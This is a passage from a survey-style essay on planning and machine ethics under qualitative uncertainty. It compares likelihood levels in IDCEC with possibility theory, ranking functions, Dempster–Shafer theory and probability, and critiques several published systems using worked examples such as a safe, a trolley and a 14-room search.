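Brandon Rozek's dissertation, *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty*, uses levels of belief in automated planning. In earlier research on planning with qualitative uncertainty, agents compared whole states. Rozek points out that people often judge individual facts instead, for example when gathering intelligence or deciding a court case. Rozek's framework, QUGAF, therefore attaches levels of belief to individual predicates, such as "the corridor is clear".

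Grading facts one by one can save a lot of work. With 20 facts that may be true or false, there are 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million, but an agent needs only 20 levels, one for each fact. However, separate levels don't record how facts depend on each other. The agent with the lockers could hold both "A is locked" and "C is locked" at level 0, but those levels wouldn't record that exactly one of the lockers is locked.

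QUGAF then compiles the graded problem into a classical STRIPS problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. STRIPS facts have no levels, so the translation must express the levels some other way. A simple method would be to create a separate fact for each level. Suppose the hospital robot finds it overwhelmingly likely (level 3) that the lift works and likely (level 2) that the corridor is clear. The starting state could then include "the lift works, at level 3 or above" and "the corridor is clear, at level 2 or above". The lift action would have a version for each level. The level-3 version would require the first fact and add "the medicine is on the ward, at level 3 or above". If the goal were delivery at level 3, the planner would choose the lift without needing any rules about belief.

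Rozek's compilation is sound, which means that every plan found for the translated problem also solves the original one. Soundness doesn't guarantee completeness, however. Some earlier translations for planning under uncertainty are incomplete, so a planner that uses them can miss a plan that exists.

A sound translation also can't correct bad levels, and it preserves any weakness in the rule for combining them. A plan with 14 steps at level 3 can be as unreliable as the search of the 14 rooms. Yet if the rule gives a plan the level of its weakest step, the robot would prefer this plan to a single action at level 2 that works 80 per cent of the time.

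### Plans that fail only if something surprising happens

The rest of the dissertation uses possibility theory, which ranks situations by how surprising they would be. Da Costa Pereira, Garcia and colleagues had already applied it to planning in *Planning with Graded Nondeterministic Actions* (1997). They give each starting state and each outcome of an action a possibility between 0 and 1, where 1 means it would not be surprising at all. A plan's *necessity* is 1 minus the possibility of the least surprising way it could fail. Only the order of the values matters, so 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance.

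Suppose a safe has three possible combinations, with possibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.2, and locks permanently after two wrong attempts.

| Plan | Least surprising way to fail | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Try the first | The second is correct (0.7) | 0.3 |
| Try the first, then the third | The second is correct (0.7) | 0.3 |
| Try the second, then the third | The first is correct (1) | 0 |
| Try the first, then the second | The third is correct (0.2) | 0.8 |

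The last plan is "necessity-optimal", because no plan has a higher necessity.

Da Costa Pereira and colleagues find such plans by setting a minimum necessity. To find a plan with a necessity of at least 0.8, the planner can ignore every case with a possibility of 0.2 or less and look for a plan that works in all the others. This turns the graded problem into an ungraded one. The planner can then raise the minimum until no plan meets it.

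Rozek instead starts with the most likely scenario and uses a classical planner to solve it. If the resulting plan doesn't have the highest necessity, the algorithm looks for a counterexample, a scenario in which the plan fails, and adds it to the problem. For the safe, the first plan would try only the first combination. The counterexample would be that the second is correct, so the next plan would try both. Rozek proves that the algorithm finds a necessity-optimal plan. In experiments, it outperformed the simpler method of repeatedly searching for a plan that meets a given minimum.

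The choice of counterexample can affect how fast this kind of search is. In *Computing Superior Counter-Examples for Conformant Planning*, Zhang, Grastien and Scala (2020) studied the ungraded version, in which a plan must work from every possible starting state. They prefer counterexamples with more "tags", roughly the features of a starting state that affect whether a plan works. One such counterexample can rule out several bad plans at once.

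*Filtering Goals of Necessity-Optimal Agents in Qualitative Possibilistic Recognition via Planning* (Rozek and Bringsjord, 2026) describes how an agent can also use necessity to work out another agent's goal. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and keeps a goal only if the actions it has seen could be part of a plan with the highest necessity for that goal. The paper translates this recognition problem into a planning problem and proves that the method is sound.

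Suppose an ambulance can reach the hospital by a main road or by a bridge that sometimes floods, but can reach the fire station only by the bridge. If the ambulance drives onto the bridge, an observer rules out the hospital, because a driver going there would have chosen the safer road.

This inference relies on the driver not putting the goal at risk by accepting a less certain plan. A driver in a hurry might risk the bridge to save ten minutes, and the observer would then rule out the correct goal. The observer also needs to know what the driver would find surprising. If the driver hasn't heard that the bridge floods, it may seem safe to them.

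### One person or a hundred

A necessity-optimal plan is the safest way to reach a goal, but ethical choices often also depend on how much harm each failure would cause. Suppose a robot must choose between act A, which has a 0.55 probability of harming one person, and act B, which the robot considers "unlikely" to harm a hundred people. The expected harm of an act is the number of people it would harm multiplied by the probability that it does. This is 0.55 for A, but for B it depends on what probability "unlikely" stands for.

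| Probability that B harms a hundred people | B's expected harm | Act with less expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | A |
| 0.55% | 0.55 | Neither |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | B |

Both 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent could reasonably count as unlikely, so the level doesn't determine which act is better.

Counting 0.1 per cent as "overwhelmingly unlikely" would settle this example, but that level has the same problem. If it covers both 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent, an act that might harm a thousand people has an expected harm of either 10 people or 0.01. More levels would make each range narrower, but differences within a range would still matter when the stakes were large enough.

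The robot can't multiply the number of people by the level either. That would give 1 × 1 = 1 for A and 100 × −2 = −200 for B, as if B prevented harm.

Some people would reject expected harm as the measure and refuse to risk a hundred lives even if the probability of disaster were 0.1 per cent. But unless they would refuse at any probability, they too need to know more than that the disaster is unlikely.

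Likelihood levels are enough to choose between acts when one is better in every respect. If act C is unlikely to harm one person and act D is likely to harm a hundred, the robot should choose C whatever the exact probabilities are. Similarly, Wellman (2013) argues in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* that qualitative models often reduce the number of plans worth considering and make decisions easier to explain, but aren't generally enough to select a single best plan.

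### Adding up the good without the uncertainty

The doctrine of double effect doesn't help here, because its net-good condition counts the value of each effect either in full or not at all, rather than weighting it by likelihood.

In the earlier example of a strike on a building, the net good was 9 if no civilians were inside and −21 if the strike killed two. The strike had to score more than 5. If civilians are inside with probability p, the expected net good is

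9(1 − p) − 21p = 9 − 30p

The expected net good is greater than 5 only if p is below about 13 per cent. It is 7.5 at 5 per cent and 3 at 20 per cent. A robot that finds it "unlikely" that civilians are inside can't tell whether the strike passes this test.

In the 2021 hospital scenario, Bringsjord and colleagues introduce uncertainty only after this calculation. The adjudicator grades its belief that the whole condition holds. If civilians are unlikely to be inside, and the strike would otherwise do enough good, the adjudicator finds it likely that the condition holds.

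That level is the same whether there might be two civilians or two hundred. If each death counts as −5 at each of the three moments, a strike that kills two hundred people has a net good of −2,991. With a 5 per cent chance of that outcome, the expected net good is −141. The adjudicator would still find it likely that the strike does enough good, which is correct in the sense that there is a 95 per cent chance of this.

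### What could fill the gap?

A designer could have the robot ignore the amount of harm and choose the act most likely to fulfil its duty, as in the study of Flight 1549. The decision then depends heavily on the wording of the duty. If the duty is to harm nobody, the robot chooses B even if B's expected harm is 5, because A will probably harm someone. If the duty is never to harm more than ten people, the robot chooses A even if B's expected harm is only 0.1, because A is certain to fulfil that duty.

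This approach also treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose a pilot has a duty to bring everyone down alive. One plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, but if it fails, 200 people die. Another has a 60 per cent chance, and if it fails, five people die. The expected number of deaths is 20 for the first plan and 2 for the second, but the first is more likely to fulfil the duty.

The designer could instead set limits, for example by forbidding any act that might harm a hundred people unless the harm is overwhelmingly unlikely. This rule would exclude B, and an official or court could easily check that the robot had followed it. But in an emergency, every available act may exceed the limit. All three options on Flight 1549 put more than a hundred lives at risk, so the robot would need another rule for choosing among forbidden acts.

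Limits on single acts also allow risks to build up. If an act has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and robots perform it a thousand times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, even though each act may be within the limit.

Another option is to grade outcomes as well as likelihoods. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues describe a qualitative version of expected utility by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, which measures how possible and how good an outcome is on the same scale from 0 to 1. For each outcome, the agent takes the larger of the outcome's goodness and 1 minus its possibility. The act's value is the lowest of these results. An act therefore scores badly only if it has an outcome that is both bad and highly possible.

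Suppose harming nobody has a goodness of 1, harming one person 0.7 and harming a hundred people 0. Act A will probably harm someone, so that outcome has a possibility of 1, and A's value is 0.7. If B's disaster has a possibility of 0.2, B's value is 0.8 and the robot chooses B. If the disaster has a possibility of 0.4, B's value is 0.6 and the robot chooses A. The method always gives an answer, but somebody has to decide how surprising a disaster must be to balance the harm to one person, and that decision is at least as hard as estimating a probability.

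The most direct solution is to give each level a range of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 5 per cent for "unlikely". B's expected harm would then be between 0.1 and 5. Since A's 0.55 lies in that range, the program could report that it needs a better estimate. If there was no time to get one, it could choose A, which has the lower worst-case expected harm. But somebody would have to check the ranges against how often such beliefs turn out to be true, and the program could no longer use the weakest-link rule.

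Probabilities also don't determine which moral theory to apply. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) covers sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes and allows for several moral theories that may disagree. A utilitarian evaluation requires numerical values for the outcomes, whereas a deontological one depends on whether the agent has fulfilled its duties. A planner that uses both kinds of theory could consider B's expected harm as well as a duty not to endanger a hundred people.

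Upreti and colleagues regard a unified system of this kind as an open challenge, partly because it would have to handle what other people believe and intend.

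## Likelihood levels compared with probabilities and other measures of uncertainty

Probabilities would give a robot much of what the levels lack, such as a way to add up risks and weigh harms. Bringsjord and colleagues want an automated reasoner to handle both probabilities and likelihoods, and they have a richer version of IDCEC that includes the probability calculus. But the Rensselaer group prefers levels for most purposes because people rarely reason with numbers and often misread them, nobody knows the probability of many propositions, and words are easier to explain.

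### Are the levels coarse probabilities?

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that likelihoods obey different laws from probabilities, so "likely" isn't shorthand for a range such as 70 to 85 per cent. In probability theory, every theorem of logic has probability 1. They argue that a person needn't be certain of every theorem, because infinitely many theorems are unfamiliar to human beings, and people can't believe what is unfamiliar to them.

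People differ from probability functions in this way, but agents in IDCEC don't. A theorem follows from any premise, so an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can use the weakest-link rule to become certain of any theorem. To keep the difference, the logic would have to count only conclusions a program has actually derived, as Pollock recommended.

Bringsjord and colleagues also give an example of a law of likelihood that they think has no counterpart in probability: if φ has likelihood 5, ¬φ has likelihood 0. But it does have a counterpart, since ¬φ has probability 0 whenever φ has probability 1. The law also conflicts with their scale, on which the negation of a certainty has level −5 and level 0 means "counterbalanced". The law may be left over from a version of the scale without negative levels.

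### What people mean by "likely"

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite research showing that laypeople have difficulty with raw probabilities, and they hope grades will be easier to understand. But words can be misunderstood too. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

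The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to avoid this problem by defining its terms, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers still tended to place such phrases closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, though less so when the numbers appeared beside the words.

An officer told by a robot that a threat is "unlikely" could misunderstand the word in the same way, and IDCEC has no number to show beside it. A system that calculates with probabilities can present its results as words or as frequencies such as "10 in every 1,000", which many people find easier than percentages. So people's trouble with numbers doesn't justify leaving them out of the calculation, though it is a reason to present them carefully.

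The argument for a conclusion usually helps explain it more than the grade does. Someone who doubts that a Monty Hall contestant should switch doors learns little from hearing that the answer is "evident", and much more from hearing that Monty knows where the prize is and never reveals it. A program could give that explanation whether it graded the conclusion with a word or a number.

### Do the odds affect moral judgements?

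In *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, Brand and Oaksford tested whether people take likelihood into account when they judge right and wrong. In one of their five dilemmas, poisonous fumes are drifting towards a hospital room with five patients, and an attendant can divert them to a room with one. In three versions, participants read that there was a 50 per cent chance of a lethal amount reaching the five within ten minutes of the accident, and that five, ten or fifteen minutes had already passed. The more time had passed, the less likely a rescue was to succeed. A fourth version left out this information, so the rescue seemed certain to work.

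The other dilemmas were the trolley problem, pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a train, killing a healthy person for organs that would save five patients, and giving a patient medicine that might be out of date. Each of 225 people rated all twenty versions on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

The odds had a large effect on how permissible people found the acts (partial eta squared was 0.40, and anything above 0.14 is conventionally called large). Only the ratings for the trolley problem didn't change. Brand and Oaksford suspected that participants didn't believe the cue, which was the length of an old, frayed wire that had to carry a signal. In a second experiment with 70 people, they stated the odds outright, for example a 25 per cent chance of saving the five. The trolley ratings then changed too, though the overall effect was smaller, at 0.23. The odds made little difference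 to the transplant case, probably because most people already considered it forbidden.

These results are a problem for an ethical reasoner that treats every outcome as certain, as plain DCEC does. The odds also affected dilemmas that people usually judge by moral rules, so the results matter for duties as well as consequences. But they don't show that people calculate with probabilities. The experiments used only four degrees of likelihood, so an agent with four likelihood levels could produce the same pattern. Participants also saw every version of each dilemma, which may have drawn their attention to the odds.

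### What does Jack think Mary believes?

Suppose a robot has to estimate the probability that Jack thinks Mary believes a shop is shut. No table of frequencies covers this, but the robot can calculate an estimate from simpler probabilities. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Jack saw Mary read the "closed" sign. If he did, he certainly thinks she believes the shop is shut, and if he didn't, there is a 30 per cent chance that he thinks so. The overall probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

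Both inputs are guesses, but so are the levels a designer would otherwise assign. If the robot has no estimate to use in place of the 30 per cent, it can try every value from 0 to 100 per cent. The resulting range of 80 to 100 per cent may be all it needs.

Giancola gives a different argument for levels, which is that people reason with qualitative uncertainty, so a machine that deals with people must be able to model such reasoning. This seems right. To predict whether a driver will brake, a car may have to represent that the driver thinks the lights are "likely" to change. But the car could still express its own uncertainty as a number, such as a 90 per cent chance that the driver has that belief.

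### The case for probability

The oldest argument that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability is about betting. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident of φ and also 60 per cent confident of ¬φ, and will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if φ is true and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if ¬φ is true. If it buys both tickets, it pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whichever claim is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that an agent whose confidence violates the laws of probability can be offered bets that it will accept and that together guarantee a loss.

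Robots don't usually bet, but a newer argument uses accuracy instead of money. Each degree of confidence gets a score equal to the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 is true and 0 is false, so lower scores are more accurate. The agent's scores add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether φ is true or false. With 50 per cent confidence in both φ and its negation, the total would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is more accurate in either case. In general, for any set of confidences that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate whatever the facts are.

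A defender of IDCEC could fairly reply that the arguments don't apply to a level, which is neither a price nor a distance from the truth, but only until the robot has to act. In the three-ticket raffle, system S lets an agent lean towards the conclusion that nobody wins. If the agent gave up anything for a reward that depended on nobody winning, it would be certain to lose.

Engineers can also test probabilities against data. If a robot gives 1,000 predictions an 80 per cent chance each and only 600 come true, the robot is overconfident, and engineers can correct it. With likelihood levels, they can test only whether beliefs at a higher level, such as 3, come true more often than beliefs at a lower level, such as 2. A robot would pass this test if its "likely" beliefs came true 55 per cent of the time and its "overwhelmingly likely" ones 60 per cent of the time, even though those labels would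 be badly misleading.

With probabilities, a robot can also accumulate evidence from independent witnesses and weigh a harm by its chance of happening. But if the probabilities it starts with are invented, its answer will be unfounded too, even though it looks exact.

### Degrees of belief for a moving robot

Bringsjord and colleagues complain that the tradition of probabilistic logic neglects arguments and messy perception, but the complaint about perception is out of date. In 1990, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern described two ways of adding probabilities to first-order logic. One deals with proportions, as in "nine in ten birds fly". The other gives probabilities to possible worlds, so it can express how confident someone is that a particular bird flies. Halpern then worked with Fahiem Bacchus and Hector Levesque on a theory of how such confidence changes as a robot senses and moves.

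Belle (2020), in *Logic, Probability and Action*, surveys this theory and its extensions. It uses the situation calculus, a relative of the event calculus in which a situation is a history of actions. The agent gives a weight to each situation it might be in, and its degree of belief in φ is

(total weight of the situations where φ is true) / (total weight of all the situations)

Each action or sensor reading has a likelihood in each situation. When the agent acts or senses, it multiplies the weights by those likelihoods.

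Suppose a robot thinks a wall is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4 metres away. Its sonar gives the right distance 80 per cent of the time, a distance one metre too high 10 per cent of the time, and one metre too low 10 per cent of the time. After a reading of 3 metres, the robot is 80 per cent confident that the wall is 3 metres away. After a second, independent reading of 3 metres, it is 97 per cent confident. It then tries to move a metre closer, with a 20 per cent chance that its wheels slip and it stays where it was. It is now only 78 per cent confident that the wall is 2 metres away.

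In IDCEC, both readings would give level 4, and the second would change nothing. DCEC also treats every intended action as successful, so the move wouldn't reduce the robot's confidence. In the theory Belle describes, a designer can make the sensor's accuracy depend on circumstances such as temperature. The designer also doesn't need an exact starting probability for everything, because the theory allows partial information compatible with many probability distributions.

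Such calculations can take a lot of computation. Belle points out that translating statements about degrees of belief into ordinary logic can produce a very large number of sentences. Under the weakest-link rule, a program only has to find the strongest proof of a conclusion to determine its level, but to calculate a probability it has to take account of all the relevant evidence, including the evidence against the conclusion.

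The formula for belief also describes only one agent, and the theory doesn't cover obligations. DCEC can express in one language that a robot ought to warn Jack if it believes that Jack doesn't know about a danger. Other researchers have combined probability with the knowledge of several agents, so nothing in principle rules out a calculus with obligations, multiple agents and numerical degrees of belief, but someone would have to build it and write a prover for it.

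### A ready meaning for the weakest link

If the Rensselaer group wants to keep the weakest-link rule, possibility theory already supplies a meaning for it. Let π(w) be the possibility of world w, where at least one world has possibility 1 (no surprise at all). The necessity of a statement, N(φ), then works like the necessity of a plan:

Π(φ) = the highest π(w) among the worlds where φ is true

N(φ) = 1 − Π(¬φ)

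The weakest-link rule follows from these definitions. "φ and ψ" is false if either part is false. The least surprising way for it to be false is therefore the least surprising way for φ to be false or the least surprising way for ψ to be false, whichever is less surprising. So:

N(φ and ψ) = the smaller of N(φ) and N(ψ)

The definitions also prevent an agent from supporting both φ and ¬φ. Some world has possibility 1. If φ is true there, then Π(φ) = 1 and N(¬φ) = 0, and if ¬φ is true there, then N(φ) = 0.

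One could derive the eleven levels this way. If every necessity is a multiple of one fifth, then 5 × (N(φ) − N(¬φ)) is a whole number from −5 to 5, and it changes sign when φ is negated, as levels do in IDCEC.

But the words on the scale would then mean something different. In a fair lottery, every ticket's win is equally surprising. Since one of them must win, each win has possibility 1, and "ticket 1 will lose" has level 0 even if there are a trillion tickets. This removes the paradox, but it also means that the agent can't record how likely the ticket is to lose. In the case of the 14 rooms, "the building is empty" would have the same level as the claim that a single room is empty. This is defensible if the level means only how surprising an event must have happened for anybody to be inside, but it doesn't reflect the number of rooms in which that event could have happened.

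The case of the two disagreeing sensors remains difficult, since no assignment of possibilities gives level 4 to both φ and ¬φ. Possibilistic logic, which attaches minimum necessities to formulae, has a standard way to deal with contradictions, which is to find the highest level at which the beliefs contradict each other and keep only the beliefs above it. The robot would have to give up all its beliefs at level 4 and below, including unrelated ones such as "my battery is nearly flat". Researchers call this the drowning problem, and some later versions of the logic avoid it.

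The group already uses necessity in Rozek and Bringsjord's method for inferring another agent's goal. In *Modeling Uncertainty in First-Order Logic*, Núñez, Scheutz and colleagues (2013) mention another logic based on possibility theory, which represents and merges the partial beliefs of several agents.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions resemble possibility theory but let evidence accumulate. They measure disbelief in whole numbers, starting from 0 for no disbelief, and an agent believes φ as firmly as it disbelieves ¬φ. As in possibility theory, the weakest-link rule holds for conjunctions. But if each independent witness supports a claim by one rank, three witnesses support it by three, and a fourth who disagrees reduces this to two. As in the earlier result for equally reliable witnesses, the outcome depends on how many more witnesses there are on one side than on the other. The designer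 still has to decide how many ranks a witness is worth and check that the witnesses didn't copy each other.

### Two logics of likelihood

Halpern and Michael Rabin's 1987 logic of likelihood has an operator L, where Lφ means that φ is reasonably likely to be a consistent hypothesis, as Delgrande, Sack and colleagues explain in *Epistemic Logic of Likelihood and Belief* (2022). Both Lφ and L¬φ can be true, so a robot whose camera and radar disagree can treat both readings as reasonably likely without contradicting itself. The robot can't then infer that "φ and ¬φ" is likely, because in this logic two statements can each be likely without their conjunction being likely.

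Repeating the operator L ("likely") weakens the claim. If φ is likely, and ψ would be likely if φ were true, the conclusion is LLψ, meaning that ψ is likely to be likely. A long chain of uncertain steps therefore ends in a weak conclusion, which the weakest-link rule doesn't guarantee. A program can always determine, in exponential time, whether a formula in this logic could be true. But the logic has no quantifiers, so it can't express statements like "every door is locked".

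Delgrande and colleagues' own logic keeps the inference from two beliefs to their conjunction. Behind the scenes, each possible world has a probability, and the agent has a threshold above one half. The agent looks for the smallest set of worlds that meets three conditions:

- Its total probability reaches the threshold.
- Every world in it is more probable than any world outside it.
- Every world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined.

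The agent believes whatever is true in every world in this set. In one of their examples, you find that your car is gone. There is a 60 per cent chance that your spouse took it, a 35 per cent chance that it was towed and a 5 per cent chance that it was stolen. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the set contains the first two possibilities, so you believe that either your spouse took the car or it was towed.

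Unlike IDCEC, this logic never leads an agent to believe something that is probably false. But it can be extremely cautious. In the search of the 14 rooms, with the same threshold and independent errors, the smallest suitable set contains every world in which no more than 12 rooms are occupied. The robot therefore believes only that at least two rooms are empty. It doesn't believe that any particular room is empty, although each has a 95 per cent chance of being empty.

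An agent can also lose a belief by drawing finer distinctions. Delgrande and colleagues describe a patient who believes that they don't have a disease and that their condition will improve, a combination with a probability of 60 per cent. When the patient splits this possibility into several versions that differ in other details, no single version is as dominant, and the patient stops believing the combination even though its probability hasn't changed.

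Belief operators can nest in this logic, but they all refer to the same agent, and every formula is equivalent to one without nesting. The logic therefore can't represent Jack's beliefs about Mary's beliefs. It also has no rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, which its designers leave for future work.

### Intervals

Level 0 doesn't distinguish a robot that has no evidence about φ from one whose evidence is evenly balanced. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes them by using two numbers. The lower number is the share of the evidence that supports φ, and the upper number is 1 minus the share that supports ¬φ. The gap between them is the share that supports neither. With no evidence, the numbers are 0 and 1, but when all the evidence is split evenly between φ and ¬φ, both are 0.5.

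Suppose a camera works properly 70 per cent of the time, and its readings are uninformative otherwise. If it reports that a person is inside, the interval is 0.7 to 1. Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. If a second camera of the same reliability also reports a person, the chance that neither was working is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the interval becomes 0.91 to 1. If the second camera reports that nobody is inside, both can't have been working. The rule discards that case and rescales the remaining probabilities, which gives an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.59.

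Rescaling can produce badly wrong results when sources conflict severely. Suppose a camera assigns 0.99 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "dog", while a radar assigns 0.99 to "parked car" and 0.01 to "dog". Only "dog" is compatible with both, so Dempster's rule makes it certain.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mentioned Dempster–Shafer theory as another way to handle propositions without probabilities, citing a 2013 paper by Núñez and colleagues that applies it to first-order logic. Núñez and colleagues found that Dempster's rule gave the same result for "and" as for "or". They therefore chose a different rule, partly so that "φ and φ" would be exactly as strong as φ. For "and", their rule takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds, which applies the weakest-link rule to both ends of the interval. For the 14 rooms, it would give an interval of 0.95 to 0.95 for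 "the building is empty", although the probability is 0.49 if the errors are independent. A false 0.95 may be more misleading than a false "beyond reasonable doubt", because it looks like a number someone could use to calculate expected harm.

| Approach | Strength of "φ and ψ" | Can φ and ¬φ both have support? | Does agreeing evidence add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDCEC | The weaker of the two | The published rules allow it | No |
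| Possibility theory | The weaker of the two | No | Depends on the rule for combining sources |
| Ranking functions | The weaker of the two | No | Yes |
| Halpern and Rabin's logic | May not be likely even if both parts are | Yes | No |
| Delgrande and colleagues' logic | Believed if both parts are | No | No rule for new evidence yet |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | The weaker of the two at both ends, in Núñez and colleagues' version | Yes | Yes, by Dempster's rule |
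| Probability | At most the weaker, and often lower | Yes, but they add up to 1 | Yes |

### Trolleys with probabilities

Several machine-ethics systems use numerical probabilities directly in moral decisions. In *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira combine a logic program that generates possible decisions with P-log, a language for probabilistic rules. A designer supplies facts, moral constraints, probabilities and values for the outcomes. The program can reject decisions that break a constraint, such as a ban on intentional killing, and then compares the rest by their consequences.

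In one of their examples, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills one person instead. Each of the five has a 0.6 probability of getting help from the others. Someone who gets help dies with probability 0.4, and someone who doesn't is sure to die. Each person's probability of dying is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the probability that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get about 0.54 deaths, and lets the trolley continue because this is less than the one death that diverting it would cause.

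This is the wrong comparison because the program counts only the case in which all five die, a mistake that having exact probabilities didn't prevent. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so by the program's own standard the bystander should divert the trolley.

Han and colleagues also varied the probabilities in a footbridge case across 11 settings, and the program's choice changed in ways that seem sensible. For example, it was less inclined to push a man off the bridge when he was more likely to die before he could throw a switch and save the others. The researchers gave the man's later revenge a value of −10, compared with −5 for the deaths of all five people on the track. In one setting, the five were certain to die if nobody acted and certain to be saved if the man was pushed, but the program still did nothing because there was a 60 per cent chance of revenge.

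Another of their examples translates probabilities into verdicts. A man has died after falling from the bridge, and the program calculates the probability that somebody pushed him on purpose. It returns "guilty beyond reasonable doubt" if the probability is above 0.95, "not guilty" if it is below 0.6, and a request for more evidence if it is in between. The probability is 0.97 if the bridge wasn't slippery and the suspect wasn't running, and 0.05 if the bridge was slippery and the suspect was running. A criminal court would have to acquit in the middle range, but the example shows how a robot could calculate with probabilities and report in the same words that IDCEC uses for level 3.

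Upreti and colleagues allow for uncertainty about which principle should have priority, as well as about the circumstances. In their 2025 framework, the value of an action a is

U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) × P(eⱼ | cᵢ) × u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ)

Here cᵢ is a circumstance, such as a pedestrian on the road, and eⱼ is a principle, such as protecting pedestrians. P(eⱼ | cᵢ) is the probability of giving that principle priority in that circumstance, and u is the value of the action under both. The agent chooses the action with the highest total. They offer the framework as a foundation for later systems and illustrate it with a self-driving car that must choose between two routes.

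The formula needs some repair before anyone implements it. Upreti and colleagues require the probabilities of the circumstances to add up to 1, which is right only if exactly one circumstance applies. But their examples include being in critical condition and having a history of heart disease, and both can be true of the same patient. The probability of giving a principle priority is also hard to test, because counting past events can't establish how much priority a principle deserves.

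Ethics can also be a limit on what a planner may do, rather than a term in a total. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) extends a family of systems that plan under uncertainty while respecting ethical constraints.

### Which choice would you defend afterwards?

Likelihood levels would probably be easiest to use in the system that Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. It accepts either numbers or verbal estimates of probability, which they call "poetic", and like IDCEC it decides by comparing arguments. It implements a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which an agent imagines looking back on its choice from each possible outcome.

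Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you take the apple, you will look back and see that you gave up a good chance of something far better. If you toss the coin and win nothing, you can still defend your choice, because you had a good chance of winning something worth far more than an apple. The procedure therefore favours tossing the coin. If no choice is defensible from every outcome, it favours the one that is most acceptable in its most probable outcomes.

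For each action, a designer lists the possible sequences of events with their probabilities. The designer also groups outcomes into ranked classes, so that a holiday can be worth more than any number of apples, and can list states that a moral rule forbids. Kolker and colleagues implemented the procedure for an automated library, using a consequence-based theory and a duty-based theory, separately and together.

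Their reason for not simply maximising expected value is that a single number can't always represent what is at stake. They also discuss why strict duties are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A rule against any act that might cause a death would forbid nearly everything, so a designer would have to set a limit on the acceptable probability of death. If that limit rises with the benefits of the act, the duty starts to turn into the kind of cost-benefit calculation it was supposed to replace. The same objection applies to an IDCEC designer who sets each duty's minimum level according to how bad it would be to be wrong.

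Hypothetical retrospection still requires an estimate of how likely things are. "I had a good chance" is a reasonable defence if the chance of winning was one in two, but not if it was one in a million. A verbal level may also be too broad to decide the case when the stakes are high, as in the choice between harming one person and risking harm to a hundred.
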